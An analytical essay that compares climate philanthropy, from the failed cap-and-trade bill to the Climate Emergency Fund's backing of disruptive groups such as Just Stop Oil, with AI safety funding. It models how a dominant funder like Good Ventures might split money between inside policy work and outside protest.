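In 2008 Hewlett committed $500 million to help create ClimateWorks, a foundation that passes money on to other groups. It was the largest grant in Hewlett's history, according to the Hewlett Foundation's *ClimateWorks Pursues Sound Economics To Reduce Carbon Emissions*. *Naming the Problem*, by the political scientist Theda Skocpol (2013), puts the foundations' total commitment to ClimateWorks at over $1.1 billion over five years. Much of the money went overseas, as Gunther (2018) points out in *The failure of climate philanthropy*, so not all of it paid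 for the American campaign.

Climate donors had been pooling their decisions since 1991, when three foundations set up the Energy Foundation to choose grants for them, much as donors can now join Coefficient Giving's funds. Applicants saved time by dealing with one funder. But according to *Strategic philanthropy in the post-Cap-and-Trade years* (Nisbet, 2018), critics said the arrangement sidelined activists and produced a movement too polite to fight the fossil fuel industry. Nisbet also cites a 2007 analysis that found the grants went to local activists as well as national centrist groups.

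### Why the bill failed

Under cap and trade, the government limits total emissions and companies buy and sell permits to emit. The main coalition behind the American cap-and-trade bill was the US Climate Action Partnership (USCAP), made up of large companies and environmental groups. Members paid $100,000 a year, and their chief executives negotiated the details of the law they wanted. The House of Representatives passed a bill by 219 votes to 212 in June 2009. In the Senate, where it needed 60 votes, several compromises failed, and the Democratic leader gave up in July 2010.

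Skocpol argues that the climate bill, unlike the health reform that Congress passed in March 2010, lacked organised support outside Washington. Health Care for America Now, a coalition of unions and community groups, had spent heavily on a national network, and each member of its steering committee had to commit at least $500,000 in resources and two staff. When Democrats lost a crucial Senate seat in January 2010, local groups pressed nervous House members to pass the reform.

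USCAP's environmental groups also had a weak bargaining position. A company could help draft the bill while its trade association lobbied against it, but an environmental group whose strategy depended on a deal couldn't walk away. AI safety groups could face the same problem, since an AI company can help write safety standards while its executives fund a super PAC that opposes strict rules.

Climate donors had also paid for campaigns aimed at the public. Al Gore's Alliance for Climate Protection had $80 million to $100 million a year, and another campaign reportedly spent about $50 million on advertising and sent some 200 organisers to 28 states. But the advertisements were appeals for general support and didn't explain what the bill would do for an ordinary family. In a national poll in May 2009, only 24% of people said they understood the term "cap and trade".

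The bill's failure wasn't simply a failure of inside work, because mass communication is outside work too. Skocpol's evidence suggests that advertising is a poor substitute for local members who will press their own representative. The bill's opponents used both. One of their organisers told PBS about touring the country in a hot-air balloon with a banner warning of higher taxes and lost jobs.

Other explanations don't depend on tactics. Legal Planet's *Theda Skocpol on Federal Carbon Policy Design* (2013) points to the recession, citing research that internet searches for "global warming" fell in states where unemployment rose. It also cites evidence that conservative representatives from poor districts with high emissions vote against carbon limits. Many environmentalists blamed President Obama for putting health care first.

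Skocpol answers the recession argument by pointing out that health reform passed in the same bad economy. This is a fair reply, but the two bills were at different stages in Congress, which weakens her comparison. The health bill had already passed the Senate in December 2009, so local pressure mostly had to work on the House. The climate bill had passed the House and was stuck in the Senate. Skocpol accepts that the 60-vote rule and the regional split among Democrats made the climate bill's failure unsurprising. Her figures also show that the gap between the parties' environmental voting scores grew from 29 points in 1990 to 73.5 in 2010. A better network might have kept the support of some Democrats from coal states, but it's hard to see how it would have won over Republicans.

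The case is therefore good evidence that a well-funded expert strategy can fail, and much weaker evidence that organisers would have saved it. It also matters that the Rockefeller Family Fund, itself a donor, commissioned Skocpol's report, according to the Scholars Strategy Network. But Skocpol also criticised left-wing activist groups for never asking whether they could have helped pass a basic bill and strengthened it later.

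### Where the money went afterwards

Nisbet collected 2,502 American climate and energy grants, worth $556.7 million, that 19 foundations made between 2011 and 2015. The direct mobilisation row is the sum of four categories that he lists separately, and it is included in the row above it. The pipeline row is included in the row for limiting fossil fuels.

| Purpose | Amount | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
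| Renewable energy and efficiency | $140.3M | 25% |
| Communication, media and mobilisation | $151.5M | 27% |
| Direct public mobilisation | about $43.5M | 8% |
| Limiting fossil fuels | $69.4M | 12% |
| Opposing Keystone XL and other pipelines | $0.155M | 0.03% |

Foundations responded to the criticism, but gave most of the new money to groups they already knew. At least $26 million of the mobilisation money went to two recipients, the Nature Conservancy and the Partnership Project, which coordinates large environmental groups. That left about 3% of all the grants for other groups mobilising the public. Twenty organisations received 41% of the total (Nisbet says more than half, but his own figures don't support that).

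Foundations gave almost nothing specifically to oppose the Keystone XL oil pipeline, which drew some of the most visible protests of the period. Nisbet warns that foundations may have supported those protests through broader grants, and his data omit individual donors and some years for several foundations. Even so, a big failure of inside work didn't lead the largest funders to pay for disruption, which a different kind of donor funded instead.

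### The Climate Emergency Fund

The Climate Emergency Fund is an American charity founded in 2019. Its early backers included Aileen Getty, an heir to the Getty oil fortune. It has no endowment, so it has to raise the money it gives away, and it reports 5,800 donors. By early 2026 it had granted $22.5 million to 156 organisations, according to its *Case Statement* (2026).

| Year | Raised | Granted |
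|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $6.1M | $5.0M |
| 2023 | $4.8M | $3.5M |
| 2024 | $5.6M | $4.3M |
| 2025 | $4.7M | $4.1M |

The fund's recipients have included Extinction Rebellion groups in several countries; Climate Defiance, which confronts American politicians in person; and the British group Just Stop Oil, which received over $1 million in seed money. A first grant usually lets a group of volunteers pay two or three people to organise full-time. The fund covers 50% to 95% of many grantees' running costs.

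In early 2022 the fund decided to support only groups that use disruptive tactics or directly help those that do. This is channeling in reverse, since a group that wanted the money now had a reason to plan a blockade. The fund also considers press coverage when it grades its grantees, which rewards actions that shock people. The share of grantees graded B− or better rose from 40% in 2021 to 80% in 2022. This increase isn't independent evidence that the policy worked, because the fund had started choosing groups for the quality it was grading.

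The grants pay mainly for organisers' wages, but also for recruitment, training and public education. They don't pay for illegal acts, which keeps the fund within American charity law. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, the fund doesn't direct its grantees' actions either. But a small group can easily move money around. If a grant covers an organiser's wages, the group can spend supporters' donations on whatever the grant excludes.

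The fund promises that its donors are "fully insulated from legal risk", but the protesters still risk arrest and prison. By the fund's count, police made more than 3,000 arrests at Just Stop Oil's protests in about two years. In July 2024 a British judge sentenced Roger Hallam, a founder of both Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil, to five years in prison for planning to block a motorway. An appeal court later cut the sentence to four years. A donor who pays people to recruit protesters bears some responsibility for what happens to the recruits, even if the money funds only lawful work.

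### What the money bought

The most obvious result was attention. The fund's disruptive grantees got a median of 135 press mentions each, against 8 for the others. Per $1,000 granted, the medians were 3.04 and 0.11 mentions. The fund also reports that one person's disruption of a snooker tournament in April 2023 drew as much interest on Google as a peaceful march of 100,000 people that month. The fund raises money for disruption and didn't assign tactics at random, but the gap is so large that disruption very probably attracts more coverage.

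Attention can still turn people against a cause. Polls regularly found that most Britons disliked Just Stop Oil, although people can dislike protesters and still agree with them. The research group Social Change Lab surveyed the same people before and after Just Stop Oil's motorway protests in November 2022. Those who had become more aware of the group also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate organisation. This would be a positive radical flank effect, like the one Haines reported for civil rights. But the survey had no comparison group that missed the news, and a United Nations climate summit that month could also have shifted opinion. The fund also funds Social Change Lab, so the group's findings especially need independent confirmation.

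The fund's biggest policy claim concerns North Sea oil. Just Stop Oil launched in April 2022, demanding that Britain issue no new oil and gas licences. Labour confirmed in 2023 that it would stop issuing them, and it won power in July 2024. The fund assumes that this will keep 4 billion barrels in the ground, or 1.72 billion tons of carbon dioxide at 0.43 tons per barrel. It credits Just Stop Oil with 10% of that and divides by the $6.3 million the group spent, to get 27.3 tons per dollar. For comparison, it cites an estimate of 0.1 to 1 ton per dollar for Clean Air Task Force, a highly rated charity that does mostly expert policy work.

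The 10% credit given to Just Stop Oil is a guess. Labour's leader, Keir Starmer, had publicly condemned the group, and the party had many other reasons to want a greener energy policy. The calculation also assumes that no other country pumps more oil to replace Britain's. If Just Stop Oil deserves 1% of the credit and other producers replace three-quarters of the oil, the figure falls to about 0.7 tons per dollar, within the range for Clean Air Task Force. Protest could still be a good investment on those numbers, but it would no longer look dozens of times better than expert advocacy.

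The fund uses the same method for the Inflation Reduction Act, the American climate law of 2022. Its grantees spent about $200,000 on protests against Senator Joe Manchin, including at his houseboat, before he agreed to support the bill. The fund gives them 0.1% of the credit for the law and arrives at 32.5 tons of emissions cut per dollar. Manchin's vote was essential, so everyone who tried to influence him can claim a share of the credit, including the senators who negotiated with him in private. The estimate also relies on a forecast of ten years of emissions cuts, but by 2025 the fund itself said the government was rolling back climate investment.

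Other victories were partial or temporary. Extinction Rebellion blocked a main road into The Hague for 27 days in 2023, with over 9,000 arrests. The Dutch parliament then ordered a plan for phasing out fossil fuel subsidies, but not the phase-out itself. Climate Defiance claims a major role in President Biden's decision in January 2024 to pause approvals of new gas export terminals, but President Trump reversed the pause a year later. The timing makes it plausible that the protests had some influence in both cases, but nobody can say how much.

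Just Stop Oil ended its street actions in April 2025, saying it had won its original demand. Long prison sentences had also made recruiting much harder, so the group may have stopped because it had won, because it was exhausted, or both.

### Donors who left, and the fund in 2026

Some donors withdrew before the protests ended. Dale Vince, who founded the British green energy company Ecotricity, stopped funding Just Stop Oil in October 2023 and turned to helping Labour win the election. He still wanted to end new drilling but had come to think a change of government was the best way to do it. Trevor Neilson, a co-founder of the Climate Emergency Fund, went further and said disruptive protests had become counterproductive because they angered working people. Getty, by contrast, publicly defended the activists who threw soup at a Van Gogh painting.

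Other donors have kept giving but want to be anonymous. The Climate Emergency Fund's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes a 5,000% rise in anonymous donations, without giving the starting number, and attributes the rise to growing political hostility. Donors have some reason to worry. In a February 2026 letter to the Justice Department, the Nebraska Attorney General (2026) drew attention to foreign charities that support American climate groups, and listed planning and funding protests among those groups' activities.

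The fund's finances are fragile. It spent $5.18 million in 2025 and took in $4.68 million. Its cash fell from $1.46 million to under $550,000, less than six weeks of spending at that rate, though it had investments and pledges it could draw on. A new executive director took over in March 2026. The fund estimates that $12 million a year would let it fully support disruptive climate protest around the world.

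That sum is about 2% of what AI safety funders gave in 2025, so they could easily afford to fund a disruptive movement of similar size. Just Stop Oil alone spent more than ten times as much in 27 months as PauseAI spent in its first three years.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Almost everyone in Britain had heard of climate change before Just Stop Oil began protesting, and a large part of the public was already worried about it. The group's protests could therefore work by making a familiar issue a higher priority. Campaigners for an AI pause have had to explain their issue more, which is hard to do at a blockade. This difference has shrunk in 2026 as AI incidents have made the news, so the climate experience is more relevant now than when PauseAI began.

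Climate campaigners can also point to harm that people have seen for themselves, such as floods or the wildfire smoke that covered New York in 2023. The worst AI risks are still predictions. An attack by AI agents on a software platform is real evidence of danger, but people don't see it firsthand as they do smoke or a flood.

The climate case suggests that simple demands work better. A British government could stop issuing oil licences by itself, and everyone could see whether it had. A pause in AI development needs rules about which models it covers, ways to check compliance and, most of its supporters think, an agreement between the United States and China. Pause groups might do better with smaller demands that one government or company can meet. But a national pause wouldn't stop AI development in other countries, just as a national ban on licences didn't stop oil production elsewhere.

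The climate and AI cases differ most in the donors' wealth. Getty's family sold its oil company in the 1980s, so she loses nothing when oil companies do badly. Vince sells renewable energy and might gain. Many potential AI donors still hold shares in the companies that protesters want to stop. Climate protest shows that people with fortunes from an industry will fund its opponents, but those fortunes were old. The comparison will be better after Anthropic's staff have sold their shares.

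The hardest point to settle may be how a short deadline should affect strategy. After cap and trade failed, foundations had years to try something else. The climate campaigner Bill McKibben argued in Grist that even a successful compromise might have been too weak, because global warming gets harder to stop with every year of delay. Someone who expects superintelligence within a few years could say the same of a modest AI bill. A short deadline favours protest over the kind of network that Skocpol admired. Just Stop Oil waited about a year for Labour to back its demand, while health reformers had prepared long before their chance came. But a short deadline also leaves less time to recover from a backlash.

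Backlash is a bigger danger when an issue isn't yet partisan. Nisbet thinks that campaigns against the Keystone pipeline and fracking probably deepened the divide between the parties on climate. That divide was already wide, so there was less bipartisan support to lose. AI regulation still has supporters in both American parties, and a protest movement that drew mostly from the left could drive some of them away. Funders therefore have reason to consider who organises a protest as well as whether it breaks the law.

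Organisers and researchers have begun moving from climate to AI, but no major donor is known to have done so. Extinction Rebellion and Sunrise have joined campaigns against the AI industry, and Social Change Lab now studies AI safety advocacy too. These groups bring experience of recruitment, training and arrests that AI safety funders mostly lack.

The Climate Emergency Fund's closest involvement with AI is its opposition to fossil-fuelled data centres, which it has made a priority for 2026. It believes this fight could start the next mass climate movement. Data centres are a visible target for protesters, and people living nearby have complaints of their own. But a company could meet the fund's main objection by switching to clean power and still train the same models.

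## Should a dominant funder pay for a wider range of tactics?

No major climate donor is known to have started paying for protests against AI companies, so a large increase in outside work would probably need money from the field's own funders. Good Ventures has the most money of these. In 2016, its advisers developed a general argument for spreading money across rival approaches, but they applied it to causes, such as animal welfare and global health, not to tactics within a cause.

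### Worldview diversification

*Worldview Diversification* (Karnofsky, 2016) defines a "worldview" as a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours a certain kind of giving. If a year of a chicken's life matters as much as a year of a person's, then by Karnofsky's figures, campaigns to free hens from cages did about 10,000 times as much good per dollar as malaria nets. If chickens don't suffer in a way that matters, the campaigns did no good. Open Philanthropy found both views plausible and put substantial money behind each.

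The argument holds only if several worldviews are plausible and returns fall steeply as more money goes into any one of them. Karnofsky roughly guessed that, for causes like AI risk, ten times the money would do only about twice the good. Suppose a funder has ten equal sums to divide among ten worldviews. One sum does 5 units of good if spent on the best worldview and 1 unit if spent on any other. Putting all ten sums into the best one does 5 × 2 = 10 units of good, while putting one sum into each does 5 + 9 = 14.

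Beliefs about tactics can fit Karnofsky's definition of a worldview. The belief that governments will restrain AI companies only under public pressure, for example, is highly debatable, hard to test and favours a certain kind of giving. But one of his arguments for funding several worldviews applies less well to tactics. He imagined people with different values agreeing, before they knew who would be rich, that whoever got the money would spend some of it on everyone's causes. Think tanks and pause campaigners mostly want to prevent the same catastrophe and disagree about what works, so there is less need to divide money fairly between them.

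Karnofsky also said the approach doesn't suit someone who is highly confident that one option is far better than the rest. A funder who thinks research is a hundred times as useful as protest can accept his whole argument and still fund no protest. Coefficient Giving does spread its bets within AI safety in another way, with one team planning for transformative AI within a few years and its other AI teams hedging across different timelines.

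### Mistakes, skills and tactics that need each other

A single team's mistakes affect everything it funds. *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders*, which Coefficient Giving published in October 2025 under its old name, invited other donors to correct Coefficient's blind spots. It gave the example that Coefficient had been slow to recognise that advances in AI had made technical safety research more valuable. Coefficient was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had already been paying for some of that research. The example shows that a whole kind of work can be underfunded until one team changes its mind. It isn't evidence that Coefficient undervalues protest, because the underfunded work was research.

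Suppose a funder has a 30% chance of wrongly rejecting a good project. If five funders judge it independently, the chance that all of them reject it is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. But having more funders also helps bad projects. If each of the five has a 30% chance of wrongly approving a harmful project, the chance that at least one approves it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. More funders are therefore a clear improvement when a failed project only wastes money, but not when it can damage the whole field. In 2024, a forum user raised a similar worry with Moskovitz, that a more decentralised field would be less able to limit work that makes everyone look bad.

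Building expertise is another reason to start early. Karnofsky argued that staff who already know a cause let a funder expand quickly if its views change. He saw a huge benefit in having one full-time person on a cause, with a few colleagues to give informed feedback, and much less benefit in adding more people. One person who understood organising would be a small expense for Coefficient. An Open Philanthropy employee wrote that the organisation liked communications and advocacy work but had taken a while to get staff who could assess it.

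Coefficient says that money now is worth more to its grantees than money in two years, because organisations need time to hire and plan. That reasoning applies to campaign groups as much as to laboratories. Da Rui and Fournes argue that a movement can use a sudden crisis only if it has already trained its organisers. About eighty people attended PauseAI's conference in Brussels, and within weeks some of them had founded a Belgian chapter.

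The remaining argument is that tactics may need each other. Da Rui and Fournes borrow a scheme from the movement strategist Bill Moyer, in which citizens share a concern, "change agents" organise them, reformers work inside institutions and rebels put pressure on those institutions from outside. Movements tend to stall when one role is missing. Their main evidence is that Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with PauseAI but asked for more public support. She may have been sincere, or she may have been making a polite excuse.

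A commenter from CeSIA, a French AI safety group, offered a better example. PauseAI France had publicly challenged a prominent sceptic of AI risk, which a group like CeSIA would have found difficult. But the commenter also noted that the American government had banned Anthropic's Fable model without any visible public campaign. Fournes replied that one executive can undo overnight what another did, while a lasting international agreement needs organised support. Restrictions on AI therefore don't always need public pressure, though it may well make them last longer.

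### Reasons to hold back

Sign uncertainty applies to tactics as well as goals if a movement can escape its founders' control. One commenter on PauseAI's appeal passed on the worry that campaigners would build political will that better-organised interests then captured, leaving AI companies more entrenched. The example given was the Interstate Commerce Commission, an American regulator. Another reader replied that anyone who wants regulation, including think tanks, runs the risk that the regulator will be captured. This is a good reply, but a mass movement has the further problem that it can't choose why people join. A director of PauseAI Australia estimated that about half of those who join care much less about extinction than about other complaints they have about AI. PauseAI tries to prevent drift by keeping to one demand and by licensing its name to chapters, so that it can withdraw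 the name from any that stray.

Opposed campaigns can also cancel each other out. According to *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors*, Open Philanthropy made large grants to both legal arms of Americans for Responsible Innovation. Dave Kasten's complaints about Elmore included her attacks on people who work there. If Good Ventures also funded PauseAI US, it could be paying one grantee to make another's job harder. Suppose $1 million of lobbying raises a moderate bill's chance of passing by one percentage point, and $1 million of campaigning against weak compromises lowers it by one point. A donor who funded both would spend $2 million without changing the bill's chance of passing. The two campaigns might instead help each other, as militants seem to have helped more moderate civil rights groups raise money, but a funder can't assume they will.

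A large donor's name can itself harm a grantee. Coefficient said in a 2025 post that money is less interchangeable in policy than in most causes because, for example, a right-of-centre group benefits from identifiably right-of-centre funders. By the same reasoning, a grassroots group benefits from its members' money, and a billionaire's grant could make it look manufactured. The grant could also put off other donors. One individual donor's rule of thumb was to avoid anything Open Philanthropy had funded, because of its judgement on AI policy. Another forum user found this bizarre, and such avoidance is probably rare.

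The funder may also lack the experience to judge some tactics. Green-Lowe's census found few grantmakers with experience of political advocacy. Coefficient recently hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington, which should help it judge lobbying groups, but judging whether a local chapter will survive its founder's departure takes different experience.

### A model of the split

Suppose a funder has $100 million to divide between inside work (I) and outside work (O), both in millions of dollars. Returns follow a square root, so four times the money does twice the good. The same sum does half as much good in outside work as in inside work, so the total good is √I + 0.5√O.

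Spending everything on inside work produces √100 = 10 units. In the best split, the last dollar does as much good on one side as on the other, which happens when O/I = 0.5² = 0.25. Inside work then gets $80 million and outside work gets $20 million, for a total of √80 + 0.5√20 = 11.2 units. Outside work gets a fifth of the money despite being less productive, because its first few million dollars do more good than the last few million spent on inside work.

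If outside work has a chance h of doing as much harm as it would otherwise have done good, its expected productivity falls from 0.5 to 0.5 × (1 − 2h).

| Chance of equal harm | Expected productivity of outside work | Best amount for outside work |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | $20 million |
| 10% | 0.4 | $13.8 million |
| 25% | 0.25 | $5.9 million |
| 40% | 0.1 | $1 million |
| 50% or more | 0 or less | nothing |

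A one-in-four chance of harm cuts the best share for outside work from 20% to about 6%, so the funder's estimate of this risk matters a great deal. Some outside work is still worth funding as long as harm is less likely than benefit.

How quickly returns diminish matters just as much. If returns are linear, the last dollar of inside work does twice as much good as the first dollar of outside work, so everything should go to inside work. If four times the money does 2.8 times the good, the best share for outside work is 6%, even with no risk of harm. Karnofsky's guess about ten times the money implies that returns diminish faster than a square root, which raises the best share to 27%.

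His guess is ten years old, and he was thinking of budgets in the tens of millions of dollars a year. Good Ventures expected to spend about $1 billion on AI in 2026. If he was right and nothing had changed, the last few hundred million would achieve very little. But there are far more researchers to fund now, and the 2025 post argues that AI safety is still so underfunded that more money for known opportunities does a lot of good. It estimates that climate philanthropy is about 20 times as large. If the post is right, returns may still be close to linear, and the case for spreading money across tactics is weaker.

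However, the same post says Coefficient can typically offer outside donors opportunities that are 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. If funding were well spread across the field, the last dollar would do about as much good in every kind of work, so a gap that large suggests some kinds are short of money. But part of the gap exists because some groups need a donor other than Good Ventures, whatever their tactics, and Coefficient has an obvious reason to tell donors that their money would go far.

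The model also leaves out the effects that inside and outside work have on each other. In the first row of the table, outside work adds about 1.2 units, but the funder would lose that gain if its association with outside work made its inside grants 13% less effective. In the row with a one-in-four chance of harm, a loss of about 3% would cancel the gain. If outside work instead made inside work 3% more effective, the gain in that row would roughly double.

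The exact percentages aren't very reliable. Square-root returns make the first dollar extremely valuable, so the model's optimal split includes at least a token grant to anything with a positive expected effect. The model also leaves out the staff time each grant takes. The percentages also depend on how the work is divided into categories. If marches and advertising count as two separate kinds of outside work, each half as productive as inside work, outside work's share rises from 20% to 33%.

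### Subtracting what others fund

The best split applies to the whole field, so a funder should subtract what other donors spend. If the funder has $100 million and others spend $10 million on outside work and nothing on inside work, the field has $110 million. With no risk of harm, outside work should get 20% of that, or $22 million, so the funder should add $12 million. With a one-in-four chance of harm, outside work should get only $6.5 million. Other donors already spend more than that, so the funder should add nothing.

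Manifund expected funders to give $1.85 billion in 2026. The cautious 6% share of that would be about $109 million. Safety groups and donors had spent $48 million on elections by mid-October, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had raised $16.3 million in its latest drive, and the Future of Life Institute spent $5.8 million on communications in 2025. If all of this counts as outside work, subtracting it leaves a real gap of roughly $39 million, or 11 times PauseAI's most ambitious annual budget. A funder who doubts that election advertising can replace local organisers would subtract less and get a larger gap.

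Subtracting other funders' money can cause problems when a funder does it to a single grant. Around early 2023, a project was discussing a grant with Open Philanthropy when it received $200,000 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. According to someone involved, Open Philanthropy then agreed to cover the lower of the project's budgets, minus the $200,000. Open Philanthropy hadn't broken any promise, and a researcher whose own grant had once been reduced this way thought it was reasonable, since a second grant can push a project to grow too fast. But in effect, the smaller funder's money went to whatever Open Philanthropy chose to fund next.

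Habryka uses a compromise when he recommends grants. If one funder thinks a group should get $300,000 and another thinks $500,000, each pays half of its own figure and the group gets $400,000. A smaller donor can then get a group more money than the dominant funder wanted it to have, which isn't possible if the dominant funder cuts its own grant by a dollar for every dollar others give.

### Ways to spread the choice

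A dominant funder can widen the range of tactics without choosing every campaign itself.

| Method | Who controls the choice | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Direct grants | The funder's staff and the donor | They judge campaigns badly, or their name discredits the group |
| Regranting | Independent people whose budget the funder can end | They choose what they think the funder would like |
| Seeding an independent funder | The new funder's board | The first donor gets blamed for grants it can't stop |
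| Matching small gifts | Small donors, among groups the funder accepts | Money follows fame and rich supporters |
| Stating what it won't fund | Other donors | Nobody fills the gap, or others copy the refusal |

Direct grants are the quickest method, and limiting their size would reduce the damage to a grantee from being associated with a famous funder. Many of Coefficient's top grantees already want only a minority of their money to come from any one source. A protest group could cap these grants at a quarter of its budget, so that members and other donors always supplied most of its money.

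Regranting brings in new judgement, but not necessarily judgement independent of the funder. When Habryka complained in 2024 that Open Philanthropy hadn't supported his grantmaking projects, another forum user doubted that paying for a regranting programme diversifies a field for long, unless the programme comes with an endowment the funder can't take back. A $100 million endowment paying out 5% a year would provide $5 million annually, enough for PauseAI's largest plan with $1.5 million left over. However, Moskovitz had already set aside the idea of such an endowment.

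Habryka had asked Open Philanthropy for something cheaper, which was to cover the development and running costs of Lightspeed Grants. He had helped to build it so that donors besides Jaan Tallinn could use a shared system for choosing grants. By his account, staff turned him down after months of delay without asking how much he needed, and had discouraged such projects for years. Moskovitz apologised for any discouragement and accepted "a good deal of responsibility" for the lost time. If Open Philanthropy had funded this kind of system, others would have chosen the grants, and a particular march would have been hard to trace back to Good Ventures.

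Matching can happen without a formal scheme. If a group wants no more than half its money from Good Ventures, each dollar it raises elsewhere lets it accept another from Good Ventures. If its limit is a quarter, each outside dollar lets it accept only 33 cents. Coefficient has occasionally offered formal one-to-one matches, and Open Philanthropy reported in 2025 that a match, announced after a popular podcast, had raised $2.4 million for farm animal advocacy. For protest groups whose supporters have little money, a payment for each new paying member would work better than a match for each dollar. At $100 a member, a chapter that recruited 1,000 people would receive $100,000 even if each paid very little.

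A funder can say publicly what it won't support while spending almost nothing. After Muehlhauser's November 2024 post as lukeprog, a reader named Jason argued that a funder as critical as Good Ventures should be fairly open about any niche it won't fund. Someone who cares about that niche might then decide to earn money and donate to it instead of starting a group that can't get funded. Moskovitz had said he preferred to share less because people used each extra detail to attack him. Other donors might also take a refusal as an expert verdict. One forum user knew people who had treated Open Philanthropy's priorities as far more conclusive than they were.

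A funder that announces it won't pay for marches would help other donors most by giving its reason. If it just doesn't want to answer for strangers at a march, other donors can still think the march is a good idea, but if it thinks marches do harm, they can check that claim.

### What the main participants want

Berger, Muehlhauser, Moskovitz, Habryka and PauseAI's leaders all want the field to have more sources of money. In 2024 Berger called the field's heavy reliance on one funder a "structural risk" and said more donors would make the field more stable and reduce the demands on Good Ventures. Muehlhauser hoped for several funders of Good Ventures' size, with different strengths and strategies, and thought a broader mix of strategies would make the field healthier. Moskovitz wanted a more diverse group of donors to share the criticism and effort as well as the cost. Da Rui and Fournes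 list diverse funding among their safeguards against diverting money from better projects.

They disagree about whether new donors should work through the same advisers. Berger's organisation offers to build portfolios for anyone giving at least $250,000 a year to AI safety. The 2025 post said the organisation typically advised donors on their independent giving instead of pooling their money, but six weeks later the organisation turned its own programmes into funds that other donors could join. Moskovitz said he would be happy to leave Open Philanthropy's board, or to enlarge it so that his vote counted for less.

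Habryka doubted this would be enough, because staff would still take Moskovitz's preferences into account when advising someone else. His best guess was that if a new donor brought more than about $200 million, some staff should leave and set up a separate organisation. He also thought the combined grants of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures were bad for the world, so he would consider a larger version of the same portfolio worse than no change.

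The agreement also doesn't cover who should pay for protest. Muehlhauser hoped for a broader mix across the field as a whole, and Moskovitz wanted other people to fund what he didn't wholeheartedly support. Da Rui and Fournes want the AI safety community to treat movement-building as a core activity. That would be hard to do on a large scale if the community's biggest donor left the work to others.
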